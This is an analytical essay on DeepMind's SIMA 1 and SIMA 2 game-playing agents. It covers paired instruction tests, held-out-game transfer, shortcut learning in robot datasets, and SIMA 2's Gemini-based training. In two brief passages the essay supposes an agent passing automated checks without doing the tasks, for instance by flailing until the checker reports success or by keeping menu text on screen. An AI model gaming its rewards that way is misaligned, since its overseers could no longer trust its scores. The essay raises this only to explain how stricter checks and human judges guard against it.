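Suppose that a user tells the agent to mine oxygen. The agent might walk up to the right plant, aim badly and miss, which is poor execution. Or it might neatly mine the carbon next to the plant, which is competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Abi Raad and colleagues count both as failures and do not sort them. (A player who opens a menu first and then mines the oxygen also fails, although neither description really fits.)

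If we leave such detours aside, the success rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(right goal) × P(completion | right goal)

A success rate of 34% could come from an agent that always pursues the right goal but fails at two thirds of its attempts, or from one that pursues the right goal only 34% of the time but always achieves what it pursues. It could also come from an agent that pursues the right goal about 58% of the time and succeeds in about 58% of those attempts. All three would clearly beat a no-language agent at 11%, but more practice with the mouse would help the first agent and not the second.

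Some evidence suggests that poor execution is a large part of SIMA's trouble. It did worst at skills that need precise actions or spatial understanding, such as combat, building and using tools, and Marino hypothesizes that the agent struggles with precise control. But it may also pursue the wrong goals, as DeepMind had seen earlier agents do. In the 2022 Playhouse study, an agent told to touch a particular candle with a pillow picked up a different candle and touched a nearby cushion with it. Another attempt at the same task succeeded, so such agents were capable of it.

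Robotics researchers have begun to sort failures in this way. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several vision-language-action models, which are pretrained vision and language models trained further to output actions. Each model had to pick up one of six objects with a simulated robot arm, and the researchers recorded separately whether the arm reached the requested object and whether it lifted it. Reaching for a decoy counts as a failure to ground the instruction, while reaching the right object but failing to lift it counts as a control failure.

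In this test, the model π0.5 lifted the right object in 57 of 100 attempts and GR00T N1.7 in only 17. This gap mostly reflects a difference in gripping rather than in following instructions. GR00T N1.7 reached the right object 76 times, nearly as often as π0.5 with 82. In most of its failures, it reached the right object but failed to grip it.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *RoboFollow*. They trained π0.5 further on scenes that each allow several tasks, then tested it on those scenes, on rearranged ones and on new combinations of familiar words. It completed 47.3% of tasks with its instructions and 5.2% with an empty instruction, a proportionally wider gap than SIMA's. Yet its average score for choosing the right object, movement or step was only 55.7%. Its score for carrying out the right choice was 53.0%, so it rarely failed once it had chosen correctly, and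 most of the points it lost came from wrong choices.

So an agent with language can far outperform one without it and still not usually pursue the requested goal. These percentages don't apply to SIMA, because a robot arm at a table is too different from SIMA in a forest. SIMA's failures could resemble either pattern.

### The same scene with two instructions

A paired test would measure whether the instruction changes what the agent does. The tester loads the same saved game twice, gives a different feasible instruction each time, and records what the agent does as well as whether it succeeds. The table has made-up results for two agents in the kitchen, with 20 attempts per instruction.

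| Agent | Instruction | Cuts the carrot | Puts the knife away | Completes neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "cut the carrot" | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| A | "put the knife away" | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| B | "cut the carrot" | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| B | "put the knife away" | 0 | 11 | 9 |

Both agents succeed in 22 of 40 attempts, or 55%. An agent that tried to cut the carrot whatever the instruction, and succeeded nine times in ten, would score 45%, so both agents beat it. But in 14 of its 18 failures, agent A successfully cuts the carrot when the instruction asked for something else, while agent B never completes the wrong task.

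A tester can calculate language conditionality from such a table by taking how often the agent cuts the carrot when told to cut it and subtracting how often it does so when told to put the knife away. This gives 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points for agent A and 55% − 0% = 55 points for agent B. An agent that ignores its instruction scores zero, however skilful it is. Clumsiness also lowers the score, so the tester should record which object the agent goes for, even if the agent then drops it.

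One instruction should ask for whatever the agent tends to do in the scene anyway. To find out what that is, the tester could run the no-language agent from the saved game a few dozen times and watch what it does. The other instruction should ask for something the agent rarely does in that scene but has managed in a scene that doesn't prompt its usual behavior. Then, if it cuts the carrot instead, a missing skill can't be the explanation.

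The agent should also get its instruction before it has any history. In the 2022 Playhouse study, each test replayed part of a human recording and then handed control to the agent. This handover could happen when the player received the instruction, or later, when the player was already approaching the shelf. A late handover would spoil a paired test, because the player's path would reveal the goal.

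Researchers have already run paired tests on robots, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced a benchmark for such tests, with alternative instructions for familiar scenes. Results can differ greatly even between versions of the same model. In 100 scenes, Zhao and colleagues found that their version of π0.5 reached the requested object 74% of the time with the original instruction and 72% when the instruction named another visible object. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues switched the instruction in the same way for a version trained on other data. That version went for the newly requested object in 13.0% of attempts and for the old one in 86.5%.

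That second version was still sensitive to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, its success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. This comparison alone would show that the words affect the robot's performance, but not that they seldom change which object it picks up.

When Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the instruction empty or naming an object that wasn't there, the robot arm still reached for some object almost every time. The words affected which object the robot chose but had little influence on whether it grabbed anything. A test of SIMA could similarly ask for an object that isn't in the scene.

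The main obstacle for SIMA is practical. Commercial games load slowly and are hard to restore to exactly the same state, and DeepMind ran each video-game task only once per trained agent. One run per instruction isn't enough to establish what the agent does in any one scene, since the difference between a success and a failure from the same saved game could be luck. Across a hundred scenes, the luck would mostly average out. The judges already watch the videos, so their form would only need one more option, for cases where the agent competently did something else.

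## Holding out one environment at a time: what SIMA 1 carried over

To test whether SIMA 1 could follow instructions in games it hadn't practised, DeepMind left environments out of its training one at a time. For Valheim, the team trained an agent on recordings from all the other training environments and then gave it the Valheim tasks. They trained a separate agent in this way for each of the seven environments with published scores, including No Man's Sky. An environment that an agent hasn't trained to act in is called held-out, and testing the agent there without first training it there is called zero-shot.

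A raw score from such a test is hard to interpret. If the agent succeeds at 20% of the Valheim tasks, it may have carried over very little, or Valheim may just be hard. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore compared five kinds of agent:

| Agent | Learned to act from recordings of | Receives instructions | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SIMA agent | the whole training set | yes | pretrained |
| Zero-shot agent | everything except the test environment | yes | pretrained |
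| Environment specialist | the test environment only | yes | pretrained |
| No-language agent | the whole training set | no | pretrained |
| No-pretraining agent | the whole training set | yes | trained from scratch |

If the full agent beats the specialist, recordings of other games must have helped. If it beats the zero-shot agent, recordings of the game itself must have helped too. The most interesting comparison is between the zero-shot agent and the specialist, because they learned to act from recordings with no game in common. In the Valheim test, the specialist learned to act only from recordings of Valheim, and the zero-shot agent learned only from recordings of other games.

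(The team also kept Hydroneer and the cartoonish Wobbly Life out of the full agent's training, but only to watch informally how it would cope there.)

### Scores relative to a specialist

DeepMind's relative scores count the specialist in each environment as 100%. If a specialist succeeds at 20% of the tasks and the full agent at 33%, the full agent's relative score is 33/20, or 165%, even though it still fails at about two tasks in three. The specialist's score reflects what DeepMind's methods could learn from one environment's recordings, which may not be much.

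Averages of relative scores can also mislead, because games with weak specialists count heavily in them. Suppose the specialists succeed 10% of the time in one game and 60% in another, and a generalist succeeds 25% and 50% of the time. The generalist's relative scores are 250% and 83%, which average to 167%, although its average success rate is only 37.5%, compared with 35% for the specialists.

The full agent's actual average was also about 167%, and Abi Raad and colleagues report that it beat the specialist in all seven environments, with p-values from 0.0002 to 0.036. This is good evidence that recordings from one game help with another. A single network that has to learn a dozen sets of menus and rules could easily have become a bit worse at each of them instead.

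The zero-shot agents averaged roughly 90% of the specialists' scores, which is impressive for agents that hadn't trained on the game they were tested on. Google DeepMind accurately described this as doing "nearly as well" as the specialist, though the gap is small partly because the specialists weren't very good. The full agent, whose training included recordings from every game, averaged 167%, so leaving out a game's own recordings lowered the score by nearly half.

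The zero-shot agents' lead over the no-language agent is much harder to dismiss. The no-language agent had practised in the test game and could fall back on what players usually do there, but it scored just above 30%. The zero-shot agents had instructions but no practice in the game, and they did about three times as well. DeepMind didn't test a no-language agent in a game it had never practised, so nobody knows exactly how much of the 90% came from habits that work in any game, such as walking forward. Those habits probably account for less than a third of the score, because an agent's habits should fit a game better if it learned them there.

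DeepMind published the scores for each game only as bars in a chart, so exact comparisons aren't possible. Marino notes that the zero-shot results varied between environments. They were especially strong in WorldLab, and in Goat Simulator 3 the zero-shot agent did about as well as the specialist. One strong result can raise an average of seven substantially. If WorldLab's score were 150%, for example, the other six would average only 80%.

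### What the agents could do in a new game

The zero-shot agents were good at tasks that work the same way in almost every game. They could follow an instruction such as "go down the hill", because hills look broadly alike and most 3D games use the same controls for walking and looking around. They could also pick up an object by its colour, because colours look the same in every game and most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact.

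Picking up an object by its colour is also decent evidence that instruction grounding carries over, if other objects are within reach. An agent that doesn't know the game can't know which object players usually pick up, and it can't tell from the picture alone which colour the user wants. Going down a hill is weaker evidence, because an agent standing at the top might well wander down without being told to.

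The zero-shot agents fell short at skills specific to one game. Marino's examples include building a HUB (the player's base in Satisfactory), fighting a greyling (a small forest creature in Valheim), and attaching a blue sphere to a brown cube in Construction Lab. An agent may understand that last instruction and still fail because it hasn't learned how the blocks connect. That information isn't in the instruction, and it usually isn't in the picture either. Making the agent pay more attention to its user wouldn't give it the missing skill.

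Many tasks fall in between. Marino groups together tasks from different parts of the data: getting into a purple car, a blue car, a truck and a boat, driving a tractor, and going to a spaceship. An agent facing one of these tasks could learn from the others how to find a vehicle and walk up to it, but it might not know which key opens the door. Similarly, the commercial games all have menus, but an agent that can open the map in one game may press the wrong key in the next.

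Abi Raad and colleagues add that even when a zero-shot agent and a specialist had similar scores, they were generally good at different things. The specialist did well at interactions peculiar to its game and worse at common skills. Although it had surely seen people walk and turn, an instruction like "go down the hill" may be rare in the recordings of any one game. The zero-shot agent could learn from examples across many games.

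Whether a specialist and a zero-shot agent get similar overall scores therefore depends on the mix of tasks. As a made-up example that fits the pattern, suppose the specialist succeeds at 30% of the common tasks and 50% of the game-specific ones, while the zero-shot agent succeeds at 60% and 20%.

| Share of common tasks in the test | Specialist | Zero-shot agent | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
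| 20% | 46% | 28% | 61% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 80% | 34% | 52% | 153% |

Every row compares the same agents, but the zero-shot agent looks poor, equal or far superior depending on the task. The 90% average therefore partly reflects DeepMind's choice of tasks. A user who mainly wants help with crafting in an unfamiliar game would get much less from a zero-shot agent than 90% suggests.

The example also shows a simple way the full agent could beat both. If it matched the zero-shot agent's success rate on common tasks and the specialist's on game-specific ones, it would succeed at 55% of an even mix, for a relative score of about 138%.

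### Why WorldLab was easy

WorldLab shows how a favourable mix of tests can help an agent's results. Abi Raad and colleagues explain that its tests contain a larger share of general skills, such as recognising objects by colour, because the team used them as quick checks of an agent's abilities.

WorldLab also shares an engine and some implementation details with DeepMind's other research environments. They differ in visual style, objects and physics, but an agent that has practised grabbing things in Playhouse may be able to grab them in much the same way in WorldLab. It would have no such closely related environment to learn from before playing a commercial game from an outside studio.

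The WorldLab specialist was also at a disadvantage, because some of its training recordings came from earlier versions of the environment with different dynamics and a different mix of tasks. An agent with experience of many environments may cope better with the change to the newer version. If so, WorldLab's relative score was high partly because the specialist's score, the denominator, was low.

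The WorldLab result comes from simple tests in a closely related environment, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would do in an arbitrary commercial game, though none of this makes the result wrong.

### Had the agent really never seen the game?

The zero-shot agents had never trained to act in the held-out game, but in some cases their vision models had already been trained on images from it. All the agents with pretrained vision used the same vision models, which the team had tuned on images from a subset of the environments. If that subset included Valheim, for example, the "Valheim zero-shot" agent's vision models would already have adapted to Valheim's trees.

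How much this matters depends on how much the vision models contribute, which the no-pretraining agent's lower scores partly show. Marino says that pretrained vision helped in every environment, but the p-values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.244, so in some games the benefit was too small or too variable for these tests to confirm.

That still doesn't show how much pretrained vision helps with transfer, because the no-pretraining agent trained on all the environments, including the one in each test. To find out, the team would have needed to train agents without pretrained vision and with one game left out. If those agents had done nearly as well as the zero-shot agents, learning to act in the other environments would explain most of the transfer.

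Goat Simulator 3 is the cleanest case, because the team hadn't tuned the vision models on it. The zero-shot agent, which had learned to act in other games, still performed comparably to the specialist, which had learned in Goat Simulator 3 itself. Abi Raad and colleagues conclude that the visual components alone don't drive the transfer. This seems right, since both agents had the same vision models and differed in where they had learned to act.

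The clearest case of transfer was also measured against a weak baseline. The team had relatively little data for Goat Simulator 3, so it worried that a specialist would overfit, memorising its few recordings instead of learning anything general from them. It evaluated that specialist every 200,000 training steps and kept the best version, from step 400,000, while the other agents trained for 1.2 million steps. Choosing the best version after evaluation favours the specialist, so the comparison is, if anything, slightly unfair to the agents trained on many games. But this choice can't make up for the lack of data, and with ten times as much, the specialist might have done much better than the zero-shot agent.

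The team didn't do this for the other six specialists. Each trained for the full 1.2 million steps on recordings of a single environment, while the full agent spread the same number of steps over all the environments. Some of those specialists might also have played better if the team had stopped training them sooner, in which case every relative score in their games would be too high. They had more data, though, and DeepMind's earlier agents sometimes played better after overfitting, so it's hard to guess how large this effect is.

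The specialists also used the shared vision models, which had learned from images of several environments, so only their training in how to act was specialized. This makes them a stronger baseline than agents built from one game's data alone, and the 67% may therefore understate what a studio would gain by adding other games' recordings to its own.

Luck in training could also have affected these results. Like the no-language agent, the specialists and zero-shot agents had only one training run each, and a second Valheim specialist might have scored higher. This is a small worry for the full agent's advantage over the specialists, because it beat all seven. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 128, though the comparisons aren't quite independent because they all use the same full agent. Luck is a bigger worry for Goat Simulator 3, where the comparison rests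 on one zero-shot agent and one specialist.

SIMA 1 seems to have carried common skills to new games, and training on more games seems to have made it better. The size of the zero-shot result is less certain. For *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team used a stricter test with ASKA and Minecraft, which it kept out of training entirely.

### Many worlds and many instructions are different things

The leave-one-out experiment doesn't show that training an agent on more games makes it follow instructions more faithfully, because data can be more varied either by covering more worlds or by including a wider range of instructions from people in the same scene.

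Suppose a dataset covers ten games, each with one kitchen. Players always cut carrots in the first kitchen, always wash plates in the second, and so on. The ten instructions are equally common, so someone who hasn't seen the scene is uncertain about the instruction by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Anyone who recognises the kitchen knows the instruction, which reduces the uncertainty to zero. An agent could therefore learn all ten tasks without learning to use language. If players instead received the same ten instructions equally often in a single kitchen, the dataset would have fewer worlds and no more instructions, but recognising the kitchen would no longer reveal the task, and all 3.3 bits would remain.

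The limit on what language can contribute during training, H(G|O), is an average over all the scenes in the data. Adding a game adds scenes but doesn't make any one scene less predictable, so an eleventh game whose scenes are as predictable as those in the first ten leaves the limit unchanged.

Marino makes a related distinction between variety in what an agent sees and does and variety in its tasks. He argues that in the mid-2010s, researchers usually had either many different-looking games in which the only task was to win, or many tasks in worlds that all looked alike. SIMA has more of both kinds of variety. As the ten kitchens show, it also matters whether several of the tasks occur in the same place, not just how many tasks there are in total.

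Robotics researchers have run into this problem with Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of over a million robot recordings that many laboratories collected separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the dataset. The laboratories' collections hardly overlap visually and each has little variety, so a policy can often identify the collection from the background and infer the likely task from that.

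Xing and colleagues put this into a formula. Take two collections of equal size with no tasks and no camera views in common, and assume that within each collection the view is unrelated to the task. Seeing the view then reveals which collection a recording belongs to, and this gives exactly 1 bit of information about the task. To express how strong the link is, they divide twice this information by the total uncertainty about task and view:

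2I(u,v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 4 / (4 + C)

Here u is the task, v is the view, and C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the views in each of the two collections. The result follows because H(u) is 1 bit for the choice of collection plus the average entropy of the tasks within a collection, and likewise for H(v). With one task and one view in each collection, C is zero and the link is 1, its maximum. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely views in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The link can be zero only if the collections overlap.

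When they then varied a simulated robot arm's training data, more variety within each collection, or less distance between the two collections, generally made the policies rely less on the camera view. But the wrong kind of variety did harm. When they raised the number of camera views from two to ten by giving every task its own view, one model's success on new combinations of task and view dropped to zero. The pictures were more varied, but each one now revealed which task it was, as in the example of the ten kitchens.

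Xing and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with two cameras and two objects, using π0, a predecessor of π0.5. At first, the training recordings showed each object from only one camera's viewpoint. When they swapped the combinations, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often went for the object it associated with the viewpoint. They scored this tendency at 0.6, where 0 means no such mistakes. Then they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints. The score fell to 0, and success with the swapped combinations rose to 75%. The third object gave each viewpoint a second possible instruction, but it also gave the two sets of recordings something in common, so we can't tell from this experiment which helped more.

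SIMA's games resemble these collections in some ways. A policy can surely distinguish Valheim from No Man's Sky from a single frame, and players do different things in them. But people give many of the same instructions in both, such as to turn left or go forward, and these shared instructions work a bit like the third object. The people who set SIMA's instructions could ask for anything that the scene allowed, whereas a robotics laboratory often plans a short list of tasks in advance. SIMA's data may therefore be less fragmented than the robots'. DeepMind could measure the fragmentation by having someone guess the instruction from the first frame of each recording.

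*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence on instructions within a scene, using recordings of robots driving around. A recording of a robot driving straight down a walkway contains only that one choice. Glossop and colleagues had a vision-language model look at such a moment and suggest something else the robot could have done, such as turning right at an orange table. A simpler policy, trained on basic commands like "turn right", then produced the matching movement, which they added to the recording as an alternative ending. This paired the same picture with several instructions and a different action for each.

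Glossop and colleagues collected no new recordings, so the robot's data covered no new places. Yet the policy trained on the expanded data succeeded twice as often as one trained on the original data, in tests with 27 instructions in three environments. Part of the gain could come from the richer wording of the new instructions rather than from having several per scene. The researchers justify the method by the mutual information between instruction and action, the same quantity that limits SIMA's cloning, but admit that their procedure is only heuristically linked to it.

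Training on more worlds may still help with obedience indirectly. An agent that relies on default behaviour has to learn a separate habit for every kind of scene, while the rule "pick up the object of the colour in the instruction" works in all of them. As the number of games grows, the habits take up more of the network's capacity and the rule doesn't, so a network with limited capacity may come to rely on the rule even if the scenes are just as predictable as before. The colour tasks in held-out games fit this explanation. But habits can be general too, such as "pick up whatever is nearest", and more games would strengthen those just as well.

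SIMA's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because leaving out a game removed its pictures, instructions and recordings all at once. A team could separate them by training four agents on the same total number of recordings, one for each combination of few or many games and one or many instructions per starting scene. It would then test each agent in a held-out game by giving it two different instructions from the same saved state. If more games mainly improve skill, the agents trained on many games should handle the controls better but still often do what is usual in that scene, whatever the instruction. If more games also improve obedience, the agent trained on many games with one instruction per scene should switch tasks when the instruction changes.

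## SIMA 2: what changed when the agent was built on a language model

SIMA 1 had separate networks for seeing, reading and acting, and it learned its words from the labels on recorded play. SIMA 2 replaces those networks with a single Gemini model. That model had already learned what campfires and spaceships are from huge amounts of text and images, but it could hardly play a game, so DeepMind still had to teach it to act.

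The team chose Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. The larger Gemini Pro generally reasons better, but the game keeps running while the agent computes its next action, so a slower model's plan can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

### Teaching Gemini to play

Training started with supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns to reproduce examples of the desired output. Most of the examples came from people playing. According to *SIMA 2*, the team cut the bulk of the recordings into spans, each with one instruction and the frames and actions that belong to it. Most of these recordings came from free play and setter-solver sessions. The team also recorded set tasks, in which the player started from a saved game with an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe" and stopped when the task was done or time ran out. Because the instruction comes first and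 the recording ends with the task, the label describes the play more accurately than a hindsight label usually would.

The team mixed the recordings with Gemini's ordinary, non-game training data. A model that trains on one narrow kind of data tends to lose what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting), and lists of key presses look very different from the text that Gemini learned from. The SIMA Team found the mixture crucial for keeping Gemini's vision, dialogue and reasoning, without which there would be little point in starting from Gemini.

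People don't write down their thoughts while they play, so the recordings contain no reasoning and no conversation with a user. DeepMind filled this gap with "bridge data". It picked a relatively small number of good recordings in which the player succeeded, and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue. The added text had to fit the player's actions and what was on the screen. For example, if a player walked into a dead end and turned round, Gemini Pro might add a line about having gone the wrong way.

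The bridge examples include corrected mistakes, series of instructions and questions about the scene. They also include stretches in which the agent does nothing because it has finished. Such stretches are rare in ordinary recordings because a player who has chopped down a tree goes straight on to the next thing, and an agent that imitates players will do the same.

### Practice with rewards

The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked the result. The agent earned a reward if it completed the task. It could also earn rewards by correctly answering questions about a scene. The team made these question tasks from random screenshots and questions that people had suggested.

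Reinforcement learning may have done a lot to make the agent follow instructions. Behavioural cloning trains the agent to predict every movement of the player's mouse, and the instruction helps with only a small part of that. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the requested task was done. If the two kitchen instructions are equally common, an agent that can do both tasks perfectly but always cuts the carrot gets half the reward it would get by following instructions. With four equally common tasks that exclude one another, it would get a quarter. Under the old 90/10 mix, though, it would still get 90%, so reinforcement learning gives a strong incentive to follow instructions only if the tasks within each scene are varied enough.

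DeepMind collected some tasks by placing people in random game states and asking them to look around and suggest several tasks that a player could complete from there, which should provide this variety. It found others by running its success checks over recorded play and pairing each success with a nearby saved state. This second method takes little effort, but many of the resulting tasks probably match what a player was about to do there anyway. *SIMA 2* doesn't give the proportions.

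Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the agent already does occasionally. In the made-up kitchen test, Agent A put the knife away in 4 of 20 attempts when told to. Training would reward those four attempts but not its 14 neatly cut carrots, so the agent would become more likely to put the knife away. An agent that never put the knife away would have no successful attempts to learn from.

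An agent might also learn to pass by doing everything within reach until the checking program reports success. The SIMA Team added shaped rewards, which are given for something besides final success, to some tasks to improve instruction following and controllability. The team doesn't specify what the agent had to do to earn them, though taking fewer detours would be an obvious candidate.

### Tomatoes, emoji and sketches

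In one demonstration, a user told SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato". The agent wrote in its internal reasoning that this meant the red house down the street, and walked there. The link between tomatoes and red came from Gemini's earlier training, and the agent learned how to walk to a house from the recordings of play.

All of SIMA 2's training in how to act was in English, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Gemini already represents "fell", "chop down" and their French equivalents in similar ways, so what SIMA 2 learns about one phrase in a game can carry over to the others.

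SIMA 2 also chops down a tree when the user sends axe and tree emojis. When a user showed the agent a sketch of a tree and told it to find such an object and interact with it appropriately, the agent found a tree and chopped it down.

These demonstrations vary in how strongly they show that the agent follows instructions. An agent near a tree may well chop it down whatever the user sends, so the emoji and sketch videos could have looked much the same if the agent had ignored the prompts. The tomato instruction is better evidence because players don't generally seek out red houses, although a bright house might attract an agent anyway. A paired test would add a second attempt with "colored like a lemon", on a street with both a red and a yellow house, to see whether the agent's destination changed.

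In a longer example, a user told SIMA 2 to go up to the second floor, turn left into the room with the tentacle, and fetch a VR headset from the end of the hall. SIMA 2 completed each step and reported its progress. This is harder to explain as default behaviour, because an agent might wander upstairs by chance but is unlikely to do all three steps in the right order.

SIMA 2 can also move around in a game to find the answer to a question. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked over to one, read the text on the screen and answered that they appeared to be plants containing carbon. SIMA 1 couldn't have answered, because it produced no text.

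All of these are single examples that DeepMind selected. They establish that SIMA 2 can do such things, but not how often it succeeds.

### Tests that are harder to pass by luck

DeepMind also added many more tasks to the tests, in some cases at least ten times as many, and tightened the automatic checks in three ways.

In 2024, checks for on-screen text passed the agent as soon as the text appeared. An agent that opened the map by accident while navigating the menus could therefore succeed at "open the map", even if it closed the map immediately. For suitable tasks, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds.

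Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after it has finished. An agent that collects the wood and then goes to fight a boar fails the task. The SIMA Team wanted to know whether the agent recognises that it has finished, because a user can't easily give the next instruction to an agent that has already started something else.

The third change was to add many more chained tasks, in which the agent receives each instruction only after completing the previous one and must complete them all to succeed. An agent that just continues what it was doing fails the later steps, as it would fail the tasks that replaced SIMA 1's goal midway.

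Chains also magnify differences between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds at 50% of single steps and another at 80%, a rate 1.6 times as high. If the steps are independent, the agents complete 12.5% and 51% of three-step chains, so the second agent's success rate is about four times as high.

SIMA 1 scores lower on the new suite than on the old one. Its training included predicting whether it had completed its goal, but an agent can predict that correctly and still carry on. DeepMind had specifically trained SIMA 2 to stand still, which the new tests partly reward. This is fair to test because users want an agent that stops, but SIMA 2's lead is therefore not entirely due to better understanding or aim.

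It's hard to say how much the stricter checks lowered SIMA 1's score. *One Agent, Many Environments* reports that in 2024 SIMA 1 completed 40% of its tasks in Goat Simulator 3 and 34% of a separate set in No Man's Sky. Each figure covers a single game and different tasks from the new suite, so subtracting SIMA 1's average on the new suite from either would tell us little.

The choice of games may have put SIMA 1 at a further disadvantage. SIMA 2's ten training environments include Space Engineers, which DeepMind added after SIMA 1, and Hydroneer and Wobbly Life, which the team had kept out of SIMA 1's training. *SIMA 2* doesn't mention retraining the older agent. If DeepMind didn't retrain it, up to three of the ten environments were new to SIMA 1.

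### Almost as good as people in a hurry

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, and attributes these figures to the SIMA Team. The technical report shows the averages only as bars in a chart, but its text is consistent with these figures. It describes SIMA 2 as having effectively doubled SIMA 1's success rate in the training environments and nearly closed the gap with people. If the figures are right, SIMA 2 closed 34 of the 40 percentage points between SIMA 1 and people.

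The improvement was about the same on tasks that human judges scored and on tasks that software scored. This is reassuring because SIMA 2 had practised with automatic checks during reinforcement learning. It could have learned to pass these checks without doing the tasks, for example by keeping the right menu text on the screen. The human judges would probably have noticed this in the videos, and SIMA 2's advantage would have been smaller on the tasks they scored.

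SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at interacting with machines and characters and at handling objects. It was further behind at gathering resources and at combat. Combat can be difficult even for an agent that understands the instruction. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player typically has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, and if the deer escapes, the chase takes split-second decisions and some luck.

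Human players did not do very well either, although they had considerable experience with the games. DeepMind gave them the same time limits as the agents, and some tasks allowed only three seconds. Players often ran out of time because the connection lagged, they couldn't work the controls quickly enough, or they weren't paying attention when the task began, the last of which is not a problem for an agent.

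The team therefore also measured people without time limits, and treats their scores as an approximate upper bound on performance. People scored higher without the limits, substantially so in combat. SIMA 2 is further behind these players, who are the more relevant comparison for a user who just wants the task done and doesn't mind waiting.

The conditions also differed on chained tasks, where people saw all the steps at the start and were asked to do them in order, while the agents received them one at a time. Knowing the next step helps with planning, but reading a list takes time, so it isn't clear which group this favoured.

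None of these comparisons isolates Gemini's contribution, because DeepMind also added data, a new game, bridge examples and reinforcement learning between the two agents. Training SIMA 1's networks on the new data would show how much the data contributed, and testing SIMA 2 before reinforcement learning would show how much that training added. *SIMA 2* reports neither result for playing games, so the doubling can only be attributed to all the changes together.

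### Does acting have to be trained?

Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time on the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and Gemini Pro succeeded 7.0% of the time, even though DeepMind had worked considerably on the prompts to get properly formatted actions. In December 2025, the SIMA Team concluded that acting competently in such worlds is "a distinct capability that must be explicitly enabled through training".

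That seems right for the Gemini models of 2025 and for this way of controlling a game. Gemini Pro's extra reasoning ability helped only a little. But the untuned models also had no chance to practise, whereas a person starting an unfamiliar game spends the first minute learning how far a flick of the mouse turns the camera. This may partly explain the models' low scores.

General models did much better a year later with a little practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes in which it could write notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, keeping only those files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's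 Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes on the toy piano, the abacus or the conveyor, where the robot fits a part onto a cart that the conveyor brings. The piano and abacus tasks also tested instruction following, because the melody and the number to add changed from scene to scene, so a robot that always repeated what it had practised would have failed. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts between them they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

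Other evidence from the same autumn supports the same conclusion. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that it produced an astonishingly good painting after five tries. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every system with an architecture designed for robots. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, the period in which the SIMA Team made its claim. Within the next three months, the leading system's odds of beating the older robot model π0 rose 21-fold.

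So a model no longer always needs fine-tuning on recordings of people acting. A strong general model can do well with a few practice attempts and its own notes, though it may still need good tools. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or had simple tools for orientation. A success rate therefore reflects both the model and its interface to the robot, and the same model may do far worse with a different interface.

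Speed is the other reason the robot results don't settle the matter for SIMA. *Robot-Use Agents* describes long delays between a language model's commands, caused by slow thinking and limited internet speeds. Such delays matter less when a robot is handling a dish on a table than in a game where a deer can move away before the next command arrives. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". A model that writes code can let its program handle actions that need quick responses, but the program needs information about what is happening, and in SIMA's games it would have to get that from the screen alone.

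To test this directly, researchers could run a late-2026 model on SIMA's own tasks with the original time limits, once without practice and once after five practice episodes per task. If the model did well both times, the 2025 claim would be out of date for games too. If it did well only when the game paused for each decision, it would still need training to act quickly enough, though perhaps not to know what to do.

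### What Gemini lost by learning to play

Fine-tuning a language model on actions can destroy the abilities that made it useful. The SIMA Team checked for this with three tests unrelated to games, LiveCodeBench (writing working programs), AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The table shows the change relative to the same Gemini model without SIMA training.

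| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If the original model solved 60% of the AIME problems, for example, the finished agent would solve about 51%.

SIMA 2 kept most of Gemini's abilities, which is a good result for a model trained to control games. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, but that somewhat understates a drop of nearly a fifth in science. It also finds no significant further loss from reinforcement learning, although the loss in coding doubled while mathematics partly recovered. An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the mathematics score a lot.

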